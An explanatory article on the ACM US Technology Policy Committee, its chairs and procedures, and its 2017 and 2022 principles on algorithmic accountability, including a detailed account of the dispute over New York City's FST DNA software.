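# Key figures in the ACM US Technology Policy Committee's work on algorithms and AI

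## How the committee works, and its chairs Spafford, Kisselburgh and Hendler

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is an international professional and scientific society for computing that gives the Turing Award. Compare the Cloud's *ACM Names Alison Derbenwick Miller as CEO* put its membership at 110,000 in July 2026. The ACM also advises governments. In the United States it does this through a volunteer committee that began in the early 1990s as USACM (the ACM US Public Policy Council) and is now called the US Technology Policy Committee (USTPC).

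Six people recur in the committee's work on algorithms and AI. Eugene Spafford, Lorraine Kisselburgh and James Hendler each chaired either the US committee or the global council above it. Simson Garfinkel, Jeanna Matthews and Ricardo Baeza-Yates matter more for their work on particular documents: the 2017 statement on algorithmic transparency, its 2022 successor, and the texts since 2023 on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code).

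The ACM described USACM as its focal point for US public policy on information technology, and wanted it to be a "non-partisan, honest broker of scientific and technical expertise". Its members came from universities, government, industry and nonprofits. Barbara Simons, a former ACM president, was among the founders. The committee still used the name USACM for its January 2017 statement. Its new name, the US Technology Policy Committee, appears in the September 2019 announcement of the ACM's global policy body, the Technology Policy Council (TPC). Clarkson University's *Clarkson Professor Jeanna Matthews Named to Newly Formed Global Technology Policy Council* (2019) reproduces that announcement.

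That council started with ten members, including Vinton Cerf of Google and Latanya Sweeney of Harvard. Kisselburgh chaired it, Hendler sat on it as chair of the US committee, and Oliver Grau of Intel sat on it as chair of the European committee (Europe TPC). The council sets the agenda for the ACM's policy work worldwide and coordinates the two regional committees, but the US committee can publish without its approval.

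### From draft to position

ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025) describes the current process. A subcommittee, such as the one on AI and algorithms or the one on voting, writes a draft, which the wider committee reviews and comments on. An Executive Committee and ACM's management then decide whether to give final approval. Any ACM member in good standing may join a subcommittee if the committee's chair agrees, but these general members cannot vote.

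The Executive Committee has five regular members: the chair, the vice chair, the immediate past chair and two members-at-large. The ACM's president appoints the chair and vice chair in odd-numbered years, after consulting the head of the TPC, for a two-year term that the president can renew once. The chair and vice chair then choose the members-at-large, whose terms are staggered, so an incoming chair normally inherits one. Several others sit ex officio, including the chairs of the TPC and of the European committee and the ACM's chief executive. The chair also appoints the heads of the subcommittees. These powers give a chair a good deal of influence over which subjects the committee takes up and who drafts its statements, though the statements themselves may not show it.

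The deciding group was larger before these procedures. Larry Medsker (2024), in *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report of the ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee*, described a small executive group and a wider "Secretariat" that together decided formal positions. In the year to June 2024, the Secretariat had 19 members, including every subcommittee head and the past chairs, who had permanent seats. Four of the six people named above were members: Spafford and Hendler as past chairs, Matthews as head of the AI subcommittee and Garfinkel as head of the digital governance subcommittee. The full committee had around 200 members by the end of that year. They met online about once a quarter and otherwise worked through email lists, so the comment stage is largely an email discussion.

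The finished text goes out in the committee's name. Medsker's report describes the positions as the analysis of USTPC and not necessarily that of the ACM. This seems slightly at odds with the rule that the ACM's management must approve each text, but management probably clears a document for release without committing the society to its contents. The ACM's membership doesn't vote on drafts, so a USTPC statement can't be taken as the view of 110,000 computer scientists.

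The committee's chair did not necessarily write the statements issued during their term. The later statements list credits at three levels: lead authors, who chiefly wrote the text, then people who made important contributions, then people who gave assistance. Chairing a committee, sitting in the group that approves a text and writing the text are separate roles, though short biographies tend to treat them as one.

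### Statements, comments and TechBriefs

A position statement is a formally adopted document in which the committee recommends what policymakers, developers or users should do about a subject it has picked. During the pandemic, for example, it issued eight security and privacy principles for virtual meetings, addressed to the designers of conferencing platforms and to hosts and users. Agency comments are replies to a government body's public request for views, so the agency picks the subject and usually the questions.

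Most of the committee's output consists of replies to government bodies. Medsker's report lists eleven policy documents for the year to June 2024, of which two were statements and nine were comments, responses or letters to those bodies. Seven of the eleven concerned AI, with recipients ranging from the Copyright Office to the Food and Drug Administration.

The global council, not the US committee, issues TechBriefs. These short technical bulletins carry their authors' names and are meant to inform rather than advocate, according to Stuart Shapiro (2024) in *ACM Technology Policy Council TechBriefs Committee FY 2024 Annual Report*. The council planned one every two months in 2019 and had settled on a quarterly schedule by 2024. Members of the US committee write some of them. Garfinkel and Medsker, for example, co-wrote one on automated vehicles with five others in early 2024.

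The line between informing and advocating is less firm than the definitions suggest. In the summary of its October 2025 TechBrief on digital government, the ACM (2025) wrote that governments "urgently need" to finish moving their services online and must put safeguards in place as they do so. That is advice, even though it names no bill. Procedure is a more reliable way to tell the two kinds of document apart, because a statement goes through the committee's approval and commits the committee, while a TechBrief does not commit USTPC to anything.

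### Who chaired what, and when

The ACM's web pages vary in how reliably they record terms of office. One page about the US committee still lists Hendler as chair, alongside news about voting in the 2020 elections. The following sequence comes from the ACM's pages for individual volunteers, which are more reliable, and from its annual reports and press notices.

| Term | Chair of the US committee | Chair of the global council | Main texts on algorithms and AI |
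|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | Eugene Spafford | (not yet founded) | |
| 2016–2018 | Stuart Shapiro | (not yet founded) | 2017 statement |
| 2018–2021 | James Hendler | Lorraine Kisselburgh, from 2019 | 2020 facial recognition statement |
| 2021–2023 | Jeremy Epstein | James Hendler | 2022 statement; 2023 principles on generative AI |
| 2023–2025 | Larry Medsker | James Hendler to 2024, then Virginia Dignum | Comments to agencies on AI; 2023 statement on detecting AI-generated content |

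The three best-known texts came out under other chairs of the US committee, Shapiro in 2017 and Epstein in 2022 and 2023. The facial recognition statement did come out while one of Spafford, Kisselburgh and Hendler was chair. Any influence they had on the other texts would have come through the seats they kept after leaving the chair, the global council, or their work outside the ACM.

### Eugene Spafford

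Spafford is a computer scientist at Purdue University who specialises in security. His ACM volunteer page lists him as chair for 2015–2016 but omits his earlier years leading USACM. He was past chair from 2016 to 2018, so he had just handed over to Shapiro when the committee issued its first statement on algorithms in January 2017.

Outside this committee, he was a member-at-large of the ACM Council, the society's governing body, from 2012 to 2020, and sat on the ACM's Education Policy Committee for five of those years. In 2024–2025 he was one of the ACM's representatives to the Computing Research Association, which advocates for computing research in North America.

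Spafford's more lasting tie to the AI work is his permanent seat. The volunteer page lists him as serving a second term as past chair from 2021 to 2111. Simons has the same entry, and 2111 is evidently a placeholder for a term with no end date. Medsker's report for 2023–24 lists Spafford among the permanent members of the Secretariat, which was then helping to determine the committee's positions on generative AI.

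The January 2025 procedures reserve a place on the Executive Committee only for the immediate past chair, and do not mention a Secretariat or permanent members. Spafford's seat, listed as running to 2111, is therefore probably now more of an honour than a voting position, unless the ACM has informally kept the older arrangement. Even when the seat gave him a say in whether a text was released, it was not evidence that he had written any of it.

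### Lorraine Kisselburgh and the Universal Guidelines

Kisselburgh is a lecturer at Purdue, where she was previously a professor of media, technology and society. Her research covers privacy, ethics and gender equity. She was a member-at-large of the US committee in 2017–2018, the first chair of the TPC from 2019 to 2021, and its past chair until 2025. According to her ACM page, she also served three years on the committee that produces the TechBriefs. She never chaired the US committee, so she had no permanent seat in its Secretariat.

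Two documents from 2018 explain Kisselburgh's standing on AI better than these offices do. One is the ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct, which ACM revised after consulting its members worldwide for three years. Kisselburgh was on the task force for it. While a USTPC statement can recommend that a legislature require something, the Code sets out how individual computing professionals should behave whether or not any law requires it.

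The other document is the Universal Guidelines for AI, a set of twelve principles for governments and companies. According to the biographies in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Universal Guidelines for AI*, Kisselburgh helped develop the guidelines while she was scholar in residence at the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington, and the lawyer Marc Rotenberg helped draft them. Their backers released them in October 2018 at the European Parliament, during the annual international conference of data protection commissioners.

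The explanatory memorandum in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *The Universal Guidelines for AI After 5 Years (2018-2023)* (2023) follows the structure of data protection law, in which individuals have rights and institutions have obligations. It does not define AI beyond assuming some degree of automated decision-making, and it covers rule-based software as well as machine learning. The guidelines apply only to systems that affect people's rights.

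Two of the twelve principles concern the people affected by a decision. Under the transparency principle, someone who gets an adverse decision has a right to know its basis. The memorandum acknowledges that an individual may not be able to interpret a particular decision, but it still requires the institution to ensure that an explanation is possible. The second principle is a right to a human determination. Read literally, it would require a person to make or review every automated decision, which the drafters saw could not work for a self-driving car. They instead required a human assessment after the system has failed. This makes the principle workable, but it turns a right to a human decision into something closer to a right to an investigation.

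Most of the remaining principles impose duties on the institution that runs the system. It must identify itself, since an AI system typically has a great deal of information about a person who may not know who operates it. It must answer for the quality of its data and for the accuracy, reliability and validity of the results. It must consider physical danger to the public and attacks by hostile outsiders. It must also assess the system before and during use. This last duty is unusually strict, and the project should not go ahead if the assessment reveals substantial risks. The fairness obligation is much less strict. The drafters accepted that all automated systems reflect some bias, asked that decisions not be "normatively unfair", and acknowledged that there is no simple answer to what that means.

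Three principles set outer limits. One forbids secret profiling. Another forbids "unitary scoring", by which the drafters meant a single, multi-purpose number that a government assigns to a person. They reasoned that competition and regulation might check a private score, but nothing would counterbalance one from the state. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because it doesn't address dominant private scores, which the drafters admitted in the memorandum also carry some risk. The last principle requires an institution to shut down a system that people can no longer control.

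The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington group, wrote that national laws and international frameworks had since adopted many of the guidelines' principles. The Center is an interested party, since Rotenberg founded it and Kisselburgh chaired it at the time of its 2023 anniversary conference. Later laws that resemble the guidelines may also simply draw on the same sources, because the memorandum itself traces elements of the transparency principle to the US Privacy Act and European data protection law. The list of endorsing organisations is only modest evidence of support. It has about 75 names, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, but one entry, from Fiji, is a string of random characters.

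The ACM is not on that list. The memorandum cites USACM's 2017 statement, so ideas did pass from the committee to the guidelines, and Kisselburgh had been a member-at-large of the committee shortly before. But the ban on unitary scoring and the duty to shut systems down come from the guidelines and their drafters, and Kisselburgh's work on both the guidelines and the committee does not make them ACM positions.

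### James Hendler and facial recognition

Hendler is an AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and one of the creators of the semantic web, a set of methods for publishing data online that software can interpret. He had the most experience inside government of the three chairs. He had been chief scientist of an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, advised on the federal Data.gov project, and joined a Department of Homeland Security science advisory committee in 2015. He led the US committee from 2018 until July 2021, when he became chair of the TPC.

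The best-known product of Hendler's time as chair of the US committee is the 2020 statement on facial recognition. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *James Hendler Named Chair of ACM Technology Policy Council* (2021) singles it out among the committee's papers and describes it as a call for a moratorium on private and governmental use of the technology. A later trade article, Biometric Update's *ACM adds to its list of principles on responsible algorithmic systems*, says the committee pushed for a ban, which, unlike a moratorium, leaves no room for use to resume once certain conditions are met. The university's description deserves more weight because its announcement is about Hendler's record, while the trade article mentions facial recognition only in passing, in a report on the 2022 statement.

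Either way, the committee was asking companies and public bodies to stop doing something, which is a stronger demand than a list of principles for building a system well. The committee regularly calls itself apolitical. Judging by this statement, that rules out siding with a party but not taking one side of a live dispute about what the police and private firms may do.

Also under Hendler, the ACM filed a brief at the US Supreme Court in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case relevant to the legal protection of security researchers. The university calls the brief successful, presumably meaning that the Court ruled as the brief had urged, though that would not show that the brief influenced the ruling.

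Hendler described the job in more restrained terms than those of the facial recognition statement. "Policy is often made by people who don't understand the technology," he said on his appointment in 2021, and he said the mission was to give policymakers the technical background to make better policies. He planned for the council to produce papers on AI, autonomous vehicles, social media and privacy, give more attention to emerging economies, and find some way to reconcile different countries' conflicting rules. In these remarks he argued for involving people with technical knowledge in policymaking, but left open how strict the rules should be.

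Hendler remained close to the AI work after 2021. The US and European committees, which both fall under the council he then chaired, jointly produced the 2022 statement, and he commented publicly on the 2023 principles for generative AI. In 2023–24 he and Spafford both had permanent seats on the US committee as past chairs, but Hendler also sat in its small executive group and was an ex officio member of the TechBriefs committee.

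### The current leadership

The global council coordinates policy on both sides of the Atlantic. Virginia Dignum chaired it alone in 2024–2025, and the ACM lists her as co-chair for 2025–2026. The other co-chair is Matthews, who worked on the US committee's AI statements and, according to her own ACM page, had led or co-led its subcommittee on AI and algorithms since 2019.

Medsker, a specialist in neural networks, took over from Epstein as US chair in September 2023 for a two-year term, according to ACM's *Preeminent US Technology Policy Organization Announces New Leadership* (2023). His ACM volunteer page lists that term as ending in 2025 and shows him on the Executive Committee that year, consistent with the seat the procedures reserve for the immediate past chair. A new chair was therefore due in 2025, but ACM's public pages do not make clear who succeeded him.

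## Garfinkel, Matthews and the seven principles of 2017

In June 2016 USACM approved a new working group on AI and algorithmic accountability, which began work on a text about biased and opaque algorithms. The full council approved and issued it on 12 January 2017 as USACM's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017). ACM's press release, *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017), gave the examples of job sites that might show more high-paying posts to men and sentencing software that might be biased against African Americans.

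Garfinkel and Matthews co-chaired the working group. Garfinkel taught digital forensics at George Mason University and had written a book on the loss of privacy. Matthews was a computer scientist at Clarkson University and sat on USACM's Executive Committee.

The statement lists no authors, so the evidence that Garfinkel and Matthews worked on it comes from other sources. USACM held a panel on the principles at the National Press Club in Washington in September 2017, and UnBias' *USACM Panel on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* reproduces the speakers' biographies. Matthews's biography calls her a "coauthor" of the statement, while Garfinkel's mentions only the co-chairmanship. The evidence for Garfinkel is a 2017 article in Communications of the ACM that explains the principles on behalf of the US and European committees. Matthews later cited this article with Garfinkel as first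 author. She also thanked colleagues on the ACM's policy committees for their "many contributions" to the statement. Garfinkel and Matthews probably both helped to write it, along with others, but nothing shows who drafted which part.

The European committee then endorsed the text, and the two committees released it again as a joint statement on 25 May 2017, with the principles unchanged. ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) quotes a message from the ACM's policy director telling members that the re-release would extend the statement's effect on policy and in the media.

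### What the principles ask for

USACM gave three reasons why people may be unable to see how an algorithm reached a decision. The method may be hard to explain, openness may cost too much (including the loss of trade secrets), or revealing the inputs may breach someone's privacy. The seven principles are meant to keep institutions accountable despite these obstacles.

| Principle | Whom it addresses | What it asks |
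|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Owners, designers, builders, users and other stakeholders | Be aware of possible biases and the harm they can cause |
| Access and redress | Regulators | Encourage ways for affected people and groups to question decisions and get redress |
| Accountability | Institutions that use algorithms | Take responsibility for the decisions, even where no detailed explanation is feasible |
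| Explanation | Systems and institutions that use algorithms | Explain the procedure and the specific decision, particularly in public policy (encouraged only) |
| Data provenance | Builders | Keep a description of how they collected the training data, and explore its possible biases |
| Auditability | Nobody in particular | Record models, algorithms, data and decisions, so that an audit is possible where someone suspects harm |
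| Validation and testing | Institutions | Validate models rigorously, document the results and test routinely for discriminatory harm; publish the tests (encouraged only) |

Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on loans. As interpreted in Communications of the ACM, awareness means that the public should know to what extent a machine is making the decisions. Redress means that somebody can investigate a refusal and correct it. Auditability requires the lender to keep logs as it makes decisions, because nobody can reconstruct them after a dispute begins. Testing continues for as long as the model is in use and includes regression tests, which rerun old cases after a change to the software, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail.

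The accountability principle is the most consequential of the seven. USACM would let institutions keep using systems they cannot explain but hold them responsible for the results, so a lender could not answer a complaint by saying that nobody understands the model. It asked policymakers to hold institutions that use algorithms to the same standards as institutions where people have traditionally made the decisions. This approach does not depend on better methods of explaining neural networks, and it gives institutions a reason to avoid models they can't check. Its weakness is enforcement, because a rejected applicant still has to show that something went wrong. Without an explanation, the only evidence is records and test results, which the statement does not require anyone to hand over. The statement also does not say who should hold the institution responsible or what the penalty should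 be.

The article in *Communications* is stricter about explanation than the USACM statement it interprets. It says that an algorithm's logic, however complex, must be communicable in human terms, whereas the statement only encourages explanations. The article may be referring to a system's general logic and the statement to its detailed results, but the article does not draw that distinction.

In its principle on data provenance, USACM wrote that public scrutiny of training data gives the best chance of correcting it, but that privacy, trade secrets or the risk that people will game the system can justify limiting access to "qualified and authorized individuals". This is a sensible compromise for medical records, say, which an outside expert can examine without publishing them. But USACM did not specify who authorises these individuals, and a company that chooses them itself could keep out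 anyone likely to find fault. The exception does not justify refusing access altogether. It also concerns data, though the same argument extends naturally to source code, the human-readable text of a program.

### The model from privacy law

Garfinkel wrote in *American Scientist* that the principles were modelled on the fair information practices that privacy regulators had developed over the previous 40 years. Those practices are short, general rules for organisations that hold personal data. For example, they bar secret record systems and let people see and correct the data held about them. Legislators in many countries later turned such rules into detailed law. The article in *Communications* offers the seven principles as a basis for detailed law if policymakers decide that regulation is necessary.

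It also treats self-regulation by industry as possible, but only "when there is a consensus on a set of relevant standards". The authors hoped that their principles would help produce that consensus. They did not claim that it existed in 2017, so by their own test industry was not yet ready to regulate itself. However, they did not recommend legislation, and companies and regulators could both quote the principles with approval.

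Secrecy was a practical obstacle to either route. Garfinkel moderated the Press Club panel, and Matthews opened it. Forensic investigator Geoff Cohen told the panel that US patent law had weakened while trade secret law had grown stronger, and that many companies had responded by hiding their algorithms more carefully. He said outsiders typically got to inspect the algorithms when someone wanted to buy the company or was suing it.

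### Matthews's ten patterns

In *Patterns and Anti-Patterns, Principles and Pitfalls* (2020), Matthews listed ten "anti-patterns", harmful habits that recur in deployed systems. They range from learning spurious correlations to publishing information about a system without making anyone answerable for it. Matthews presented them as what goes wrong when people ignore the seven principles. The paper does not match each anti-pattern to a principle, but several of the matches are fairly clear.

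Using inaccurate data defeats access and redress. Matthews's example is E-Verify, a non-AI US system that checks whether employees may legally work. Between 2006 and 2016, legal workers lost about 130,000 jobs because of its errors and were delayed in starting 580,000 more. Many of these errors happened because employers gave workers no chance to correct the information. The data will never be perfect, so the remedy is to let people inspect and challenge it.

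Another pattern is reusing a system in a setting its builders did not anticipate. Police forces have used software designed to predict earthquakes to predict crime. Unlike an earthquake prediction, which has no effect on the earthquake, a crime prediction changes where officers go, and their presence affects where the next arrests happen. This is a failure of validation, since testing the software on earthquakes reveals little about how well it predicts crime.

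Matthews also warned that badly defined roles for people undermine accountability. Officials may claim that they are only following the computer's output, or the person nominally in charge may take the blame for a failure of the automation, as the pilots did after the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 shut off. Matthews suggested that people might do more good by investigating reports of errors than by approving every decision.

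The seventh pattern, aggressively resisting review, makes the others harder to find. Some vendors forbid customers by contract to publish test results, and some have taken legal action against researchers who exposed defects. Matthews argued that intellectual property should reward good ideas, not protect a firm from embarrassment. The article's restatement of the data provenance principle leaves out the sentence on trade secrets. This may be simple abridgement, since the article also cuts the closing sentences of two other principles. The main example of resistance to review is a program that Matthews had already studied in detail.

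### New York City's DNA software

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in 2010 to interpret DNA samples too complicated for an analyst to read by eye, such as a mixture from several people who had touched the same gun. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019) tell its history in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*. Several of them had an interest in the dispute over the tool, since the group included a Legal Aid lawyer, a public defender and experts who testify for defendants.

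FST computed a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

Here E is the DNA data, Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the sample, and Hd is the defence's hypothesis that the suspect did not. A ratio above 1 supports Hp, and one below 1 supports Hd. The program calculated a ratio at each of 15 places in the genome, called loci, and multiplied the ratios together. It repeated this with the gene frequencies of four population groups, and the laboratory reported the lowest of the four results. It also attached a verbal label: "limited" support for a ratio up to 10, "moderate" up to 100, "strong" up to 1,000 and "very strong" above that.

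The state's forensic science commission approved FST based on the laboratory's own validation study. The laboratory began using it in April 2011, took it offline almost immediately because of a problem, and brought back a modified version in June without reporting the change to the commission. An assistant director later said in an affidavit that the change had not affected the program's methodology.

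For more than five years the laboratory refused to let defence experts examine the source code or the executable program, even under a protective order that would have bound them to secrecy. In 2016 a federal judge ordered it to hand over the code under such an order. The experts found an undisclosed function that removed a locus from the calculation whenever the frequencies of the gene variants seen there added up to 97% or more in any of the four groups. A total above 100% should be impossible, but errors in the data produced such totals, and the function was apparently a quick workaround. After the news organisation ProPublica and a Yale law clinic applied to the court, the judge unsealed the experts' findings and the whole program. By then the laboratory had used FST in about 1,350 investigations.

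Matthews and colleagues measured the effect by running the published program with the function on and with it off. Their samples were the 439 two- and three-person mixtures from the laboratory's validation study, so they knew who had contributed to each. The function removed data in 104 of the mixtures, or 23.7%. The verbal label changed in 36 of the 1,245 comparisons with true contributors. Three correct inclusions became false exclusions, and one false exclusion became a correct inclusion.

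The group made 28,000 comparisons between 40 of the affected mixtures and 700 people who had not contributed to them, to imitate innocent suspects. They reported that the function pushed results for these people towards inclusion and turned five into false inclusions. None of the five was labelled "strong". But about as many false inclusions disappeared, and by the counts in the study's table, the total was 23 whether the function was on or off. More labels moved towards exclusion than towards inclusion. The reported skew appears in plots of all four ratios but largely vanishes in the lowest one, which a jury would have heard.

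The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) said the flaw tended to overestimate guilt. The measurements support only the weaker claim that the function changed a small number of results, in both directions. Even so, a change could matter a great deal to the person affected, who had no way of finding out. Matthews and colleagues called the number of affected samples modest and found no sign of a deliberate attempt to hurt the defence. They objected more strongly that the laboratory had changed an approved program without telling the commission or the courts.

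### Testing or reading the code

John Buckleton and other developers of STRmix, a rival program, drew a different lesson. Buckleton, Bright and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing*, reviewed 18 faults in released DNA programs and reported that people had found every one by testing or using the software. In one open-source program, they struggled to see a fault even after its developer had pointed them to the right lines. They also regarded the FST problem as one revealed by testing, because the defence experts had rerun a validation sample known as "pen B" and got a different ratio from the published one before they traced the difference to the function.

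Pen B also shows why the effect is hard to characterise. The program had dropped three loci, which amounts to setting their ratios to 1. The ratios should have been 0.53, 3.13 and 1.33. Their product is about 2.2, so in this sample the omission more than halved the evidence against the suspect. Dropping only the first locus would have nearly doubled the evidence.

Prosecutors made the same objection more bluntly. In *State's Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration*, Elson told a New Jersey court in 2021 that "science means testing", and that people validate Microsoft Word by typing and seeing whether words appear. Elson added that New York's DNA subcommittee had found no merit in complaints about the laboratory's science, and that the laboratory said it had replaced FST to keep up with FBI standards.

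The objection is right about how people usually notice faults, but it doesn't justify secrecy. The experts could run pen B only because a judge had given them the program. The laboratory's validation could not have exposed the function, because the function was added after it. Matthews and colleagues also argued that developers tend to design tests that show a system working, while an opponent has a reason to look for failures. Buckleton and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that a reader of the code could have found the FST function, and believe that defendants should have access, under supervision and a confidentiality agreement. The remaining dispute is mostly about the conditions of access.

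More recent evidence suggests that laboratory testing is a weaker safeguard than the objection assumes. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared five laboratories' validation reports with ASB 018, a US standard for this kind of software. All five could pass as compliant, yet the laboratories avoided describing errors as failures, set no limits on the software's use in response to them, and left out details that an outsider would need to check the work. The sample is small, and the paper is not wholly independent of the 2019 FST study, because Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams worked on both.

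### The courts up to 2026

Judges have not settled the matter. In February 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ruled for the defendant in *State v. Pickett*, a case about the commercial program TrueAllele. The ruling let an independent expert examine the code before the hearing on whether to admit the evidence, according to Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021). Matthews was one of two computer scientists behind a supporting brief, which STRmix (2021) lists in a reply to the ruling. The Markup reported that defence teams in two TrueAllele cases at first received only a read-only iPad and permission to take notes with pen and paper, and had to press for a copy they could run.

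New York's highest court ruled the other way the next year. In *The People v. John Wakefield*, DiFiore (2022) found no error in a trial court's refusal to order disclosure of the TrueAllele code. In March 2026 a federal appeals court reached a similar result in *United States v. Anderson*. According to National Law Review's *DNA Software Meets the Daubert Standard According to the Third Circuit* (2026), the judges held that independent testing had been sufficient without the code. They noted 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, and five unaffiliated programs that gave a similar ratio. But the developer's account in Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* indicates that the developer ran those five programs itself, so that part of the testing was less independent than it sounds. Jin and colleagues point out that the trial judge had also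 counted compliance with ASB 018 in TrueAllele's favour.

Defendants have done better when they challenged a laboratory's testing. In 2025 a federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence in *United States v. Johnston*, a case involving six biological relatives, because the laboratory had not fully shown what its testing could do, according to NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*. Vendors have meanwhile become more open. TrueAllele's maker now advertises confidential access to its code in a press release carried by Police1. Matthews has called for broader changes, arguing at a National Academies workshop in March 2024 that developers of forensic DNA software should have to follow software engineering standards, as Clarkson University (2024) reported. Unlike a right of access alone, this requirement would protect defendants who cannot afford an expert to read the code.

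### Who has used the statement

At the Press Club panel, Dan Rubins, co-founder of the legal software company Legal Robot, said that the firm was using the seven principles as the framework for its public transparency report. Garfinkel explained in American Scientist that the firm could be this open because Rubins thought its advantage lay in how it collected and labelled its training data, not in its algorithm. A company whose advantage was its algorithm would have more to lose from the same openness.

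The statement also reached Maryland's legislature, whose files of committee testimony from 2022 include a copy of the version USACM issued in January 2017. The copy does not show which witness submitted it or for which bill, so it is evidence that someone found the principles useful in an argument before legislators, but not that the principles changed a law.

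## Baeza-Yates, Matthews and the nine principles of 2022

The committee kept offering its seven principles to government bodies for more than five years. In August 2021 it responded when NIST, the US standards agency, asked for advice on a planned framework for managing the risks of AI. In its short reply, ACM's *Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), the committee recommended the 2017 statement and the ACM's Code of Ethics to the agency. The reply did not propose treating some systems more strictly than others.

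In March 2022, the White House science office was updating the national plan for AI research, and Matthews was lead author of the committee's comments. *Comments in Response to RFI to the Update of the National Artificial Intelligence...* (Matthews, 2022) asked the office to define AI as broadly as possible, so that the plan would cover automated decision-making in general. The committee argued that when a system makes critical decisions about people, the ethical and legal issues are similar however simple or complex the algorithm is.

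The comments also asked for impact tiers, which would rank systems by their effect on people and impose stricter duties on higher tiers. Neither the complexity of the algorithm nor the size of the company would affect the ranking. Systems that bear on life and liberty, or that are used in areas such as hiring, housing and credit, would need independent verification, audit trails and analyses of past failures. Complexity is a poor guide to impact because even fairly simple arithmetic, like that in New York's DNA software, could help convict someone.

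### The joint statement of October 2022

The tiers reappeared on 18 October 2022, when the US and European committees jointly issued a successor to the 2017 text. In *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*, Baeza-Yates and Matthews (2022) recommended tiers for transparency and said that the level of maintenance should also match a system's impact. Their examples of high-impact areas were hiring, housing, credit and the allocation of public resources, the same four as in March. They did not say how many tiers there should be or who should assign a system to one.

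Baeza-Yates and Matthews were the lead authors. Garfinkel is among the eight people listed for important contributions, and Hendler and Kisselburgh are among the fifteen listed for comments and other assistance. Spafford is not named.

Baeza-Yates is a Chilean computer scientist known for his work on web search. According to his *Brief Curriculum Vitae*, he was a vice president of research at Yahoo Labs for ten years, co-wrote a standard textbook on search and sat on the ACM Council from 2012 to 2016. He was research director of Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI when the statement came out, and has co-chaired the US committee's AI subcommittee.

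### What changed since 2017

| Principle in 2022 | Nearest principle in 2017 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and competency | None | Builders need authorisation, expertise in the field and a scientific basis |
| Minimizing harm | Awareness; part of validation and testing | Organisations should assess impacts routinely and mitigate harm, as well as being aware of it |
| Security and privacy | None | Protection against malicious parties at every stage |
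| Transparency | Data provenance; part of validation and testing | Systems should indicate their confidence in each output; outsiders should be able to test them |
| Interpretability and explainability | Explanation | Separate names for two kinds of explanation |
| Maintainability | Part of validation and testing | Evidence of soundness throughout a system's life, with a log of errors and fixes |
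| Contestability and auditability | Access and redress; auditability | Managers must see that records exist; audit methods should be public |
| Accountability and responsibility | Accountability | Covers the whole system as deployed, and when to suspend or end its use |
| Limiting environmental impacts | None | Estimates of carbon emissions, which should be reasonable for the accuracy needed |

Maintainability is the least new of the four headings added in 2022. *Responsible AI & AI Governance*, Baeza-Yates's (2026) slides for a National Academies workshop, places it beside the old principle of validation and testing. Privacy had appeared in 2017 mainly as a reason for withholding information, but under the 2022 principles builders also had to protect it.

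Several changes fix weaknesses in the older text. The new statement keeps the exception for privacy and trade secrets but adds that nobody should use it to limit third-party scrutiny or to avoid correcting errors. A footnote suggests that developers remove contract terms that discourage testers from publishing results, a practice Matthews had criticised in 2020. The statement also adds advice that, where possible, systems should learn from measures of actual performance and not only from past decisions. For example, a hiring model would learn from how well employees did their jobs, because a model trained on managers' past choices may reproduce their prejudices.

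The 2022 statement's clearest request to lawmakers is to mandate audit trails, which the 2017 text only recommended. It also calls for public policies that "require, or at least encourage" impact assessments, and that settle where audit trails are kept and who may see them. This partly addresses the problem of the rejected loan applicant who has no right to the lender's records. The statement makes less progress on redress, because it still only asks regulators to "encourage" ways of obtaining it.

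### Two kinds of explanation

The statement uses "interpretability" for information about the procedure an algorithm follows and "explainability" for information about a specific decision. In *Recomendaciones para una IA responsable*, Baeza-Yates similarly distinguishes understanding how a model reaches decisions from understanding why it reached a particular one. If a bank published the factors in its credit model and their weights, the model would be interpretable, but a rejected applicant would still want to know which factors counted against them. The 2017 principle on explanation already covered both, so the change is mostly in vocabulary.

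The warning about false explanations is more substantial. A bank could give a plausible reason for a refusal after the event, even though the model had relied on something else. The statement calls this a rationalisation, and says an incorrect explanation is worse than none in some settings, such as medicine, where one symptom can have many causes. It also says that explainability does not always reduce accuracy, and that a more explainable system may be preferable when the impact is high.

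### Why "responsible" and not "trustworthy"

In its 2021 comments to NIST, the committee fully agreed with the agency's call for "trustworthy and responsible" AI. Fourteen months later, the joint statement dropped the word "trustworthy". In a footnote, it urges developers to produce evidence that a system is reliable instead of leaving users to trust it without any, and gives the phrase "trustworthy AI" as an example of this mistake.

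Baeza-Yates had been making this argument for some time. In *On Responsible AI. Interview with Ricardo Baeza-Yates* (Zicari, 2022), he said that people cannot trust a system whose output is not always correct. In *An Introduction to Responsible AI*, Baeza-Yates (2023) draws a comparison with early flight, saying that the word "trustworthy" should have worried anyone offered a ticket for "trustworthy aviation" a century ago. He concedes that responsibility is also a human trait, but the law already extends it to institutions, so "responsible AI" implies that somebody can answer for the harm.

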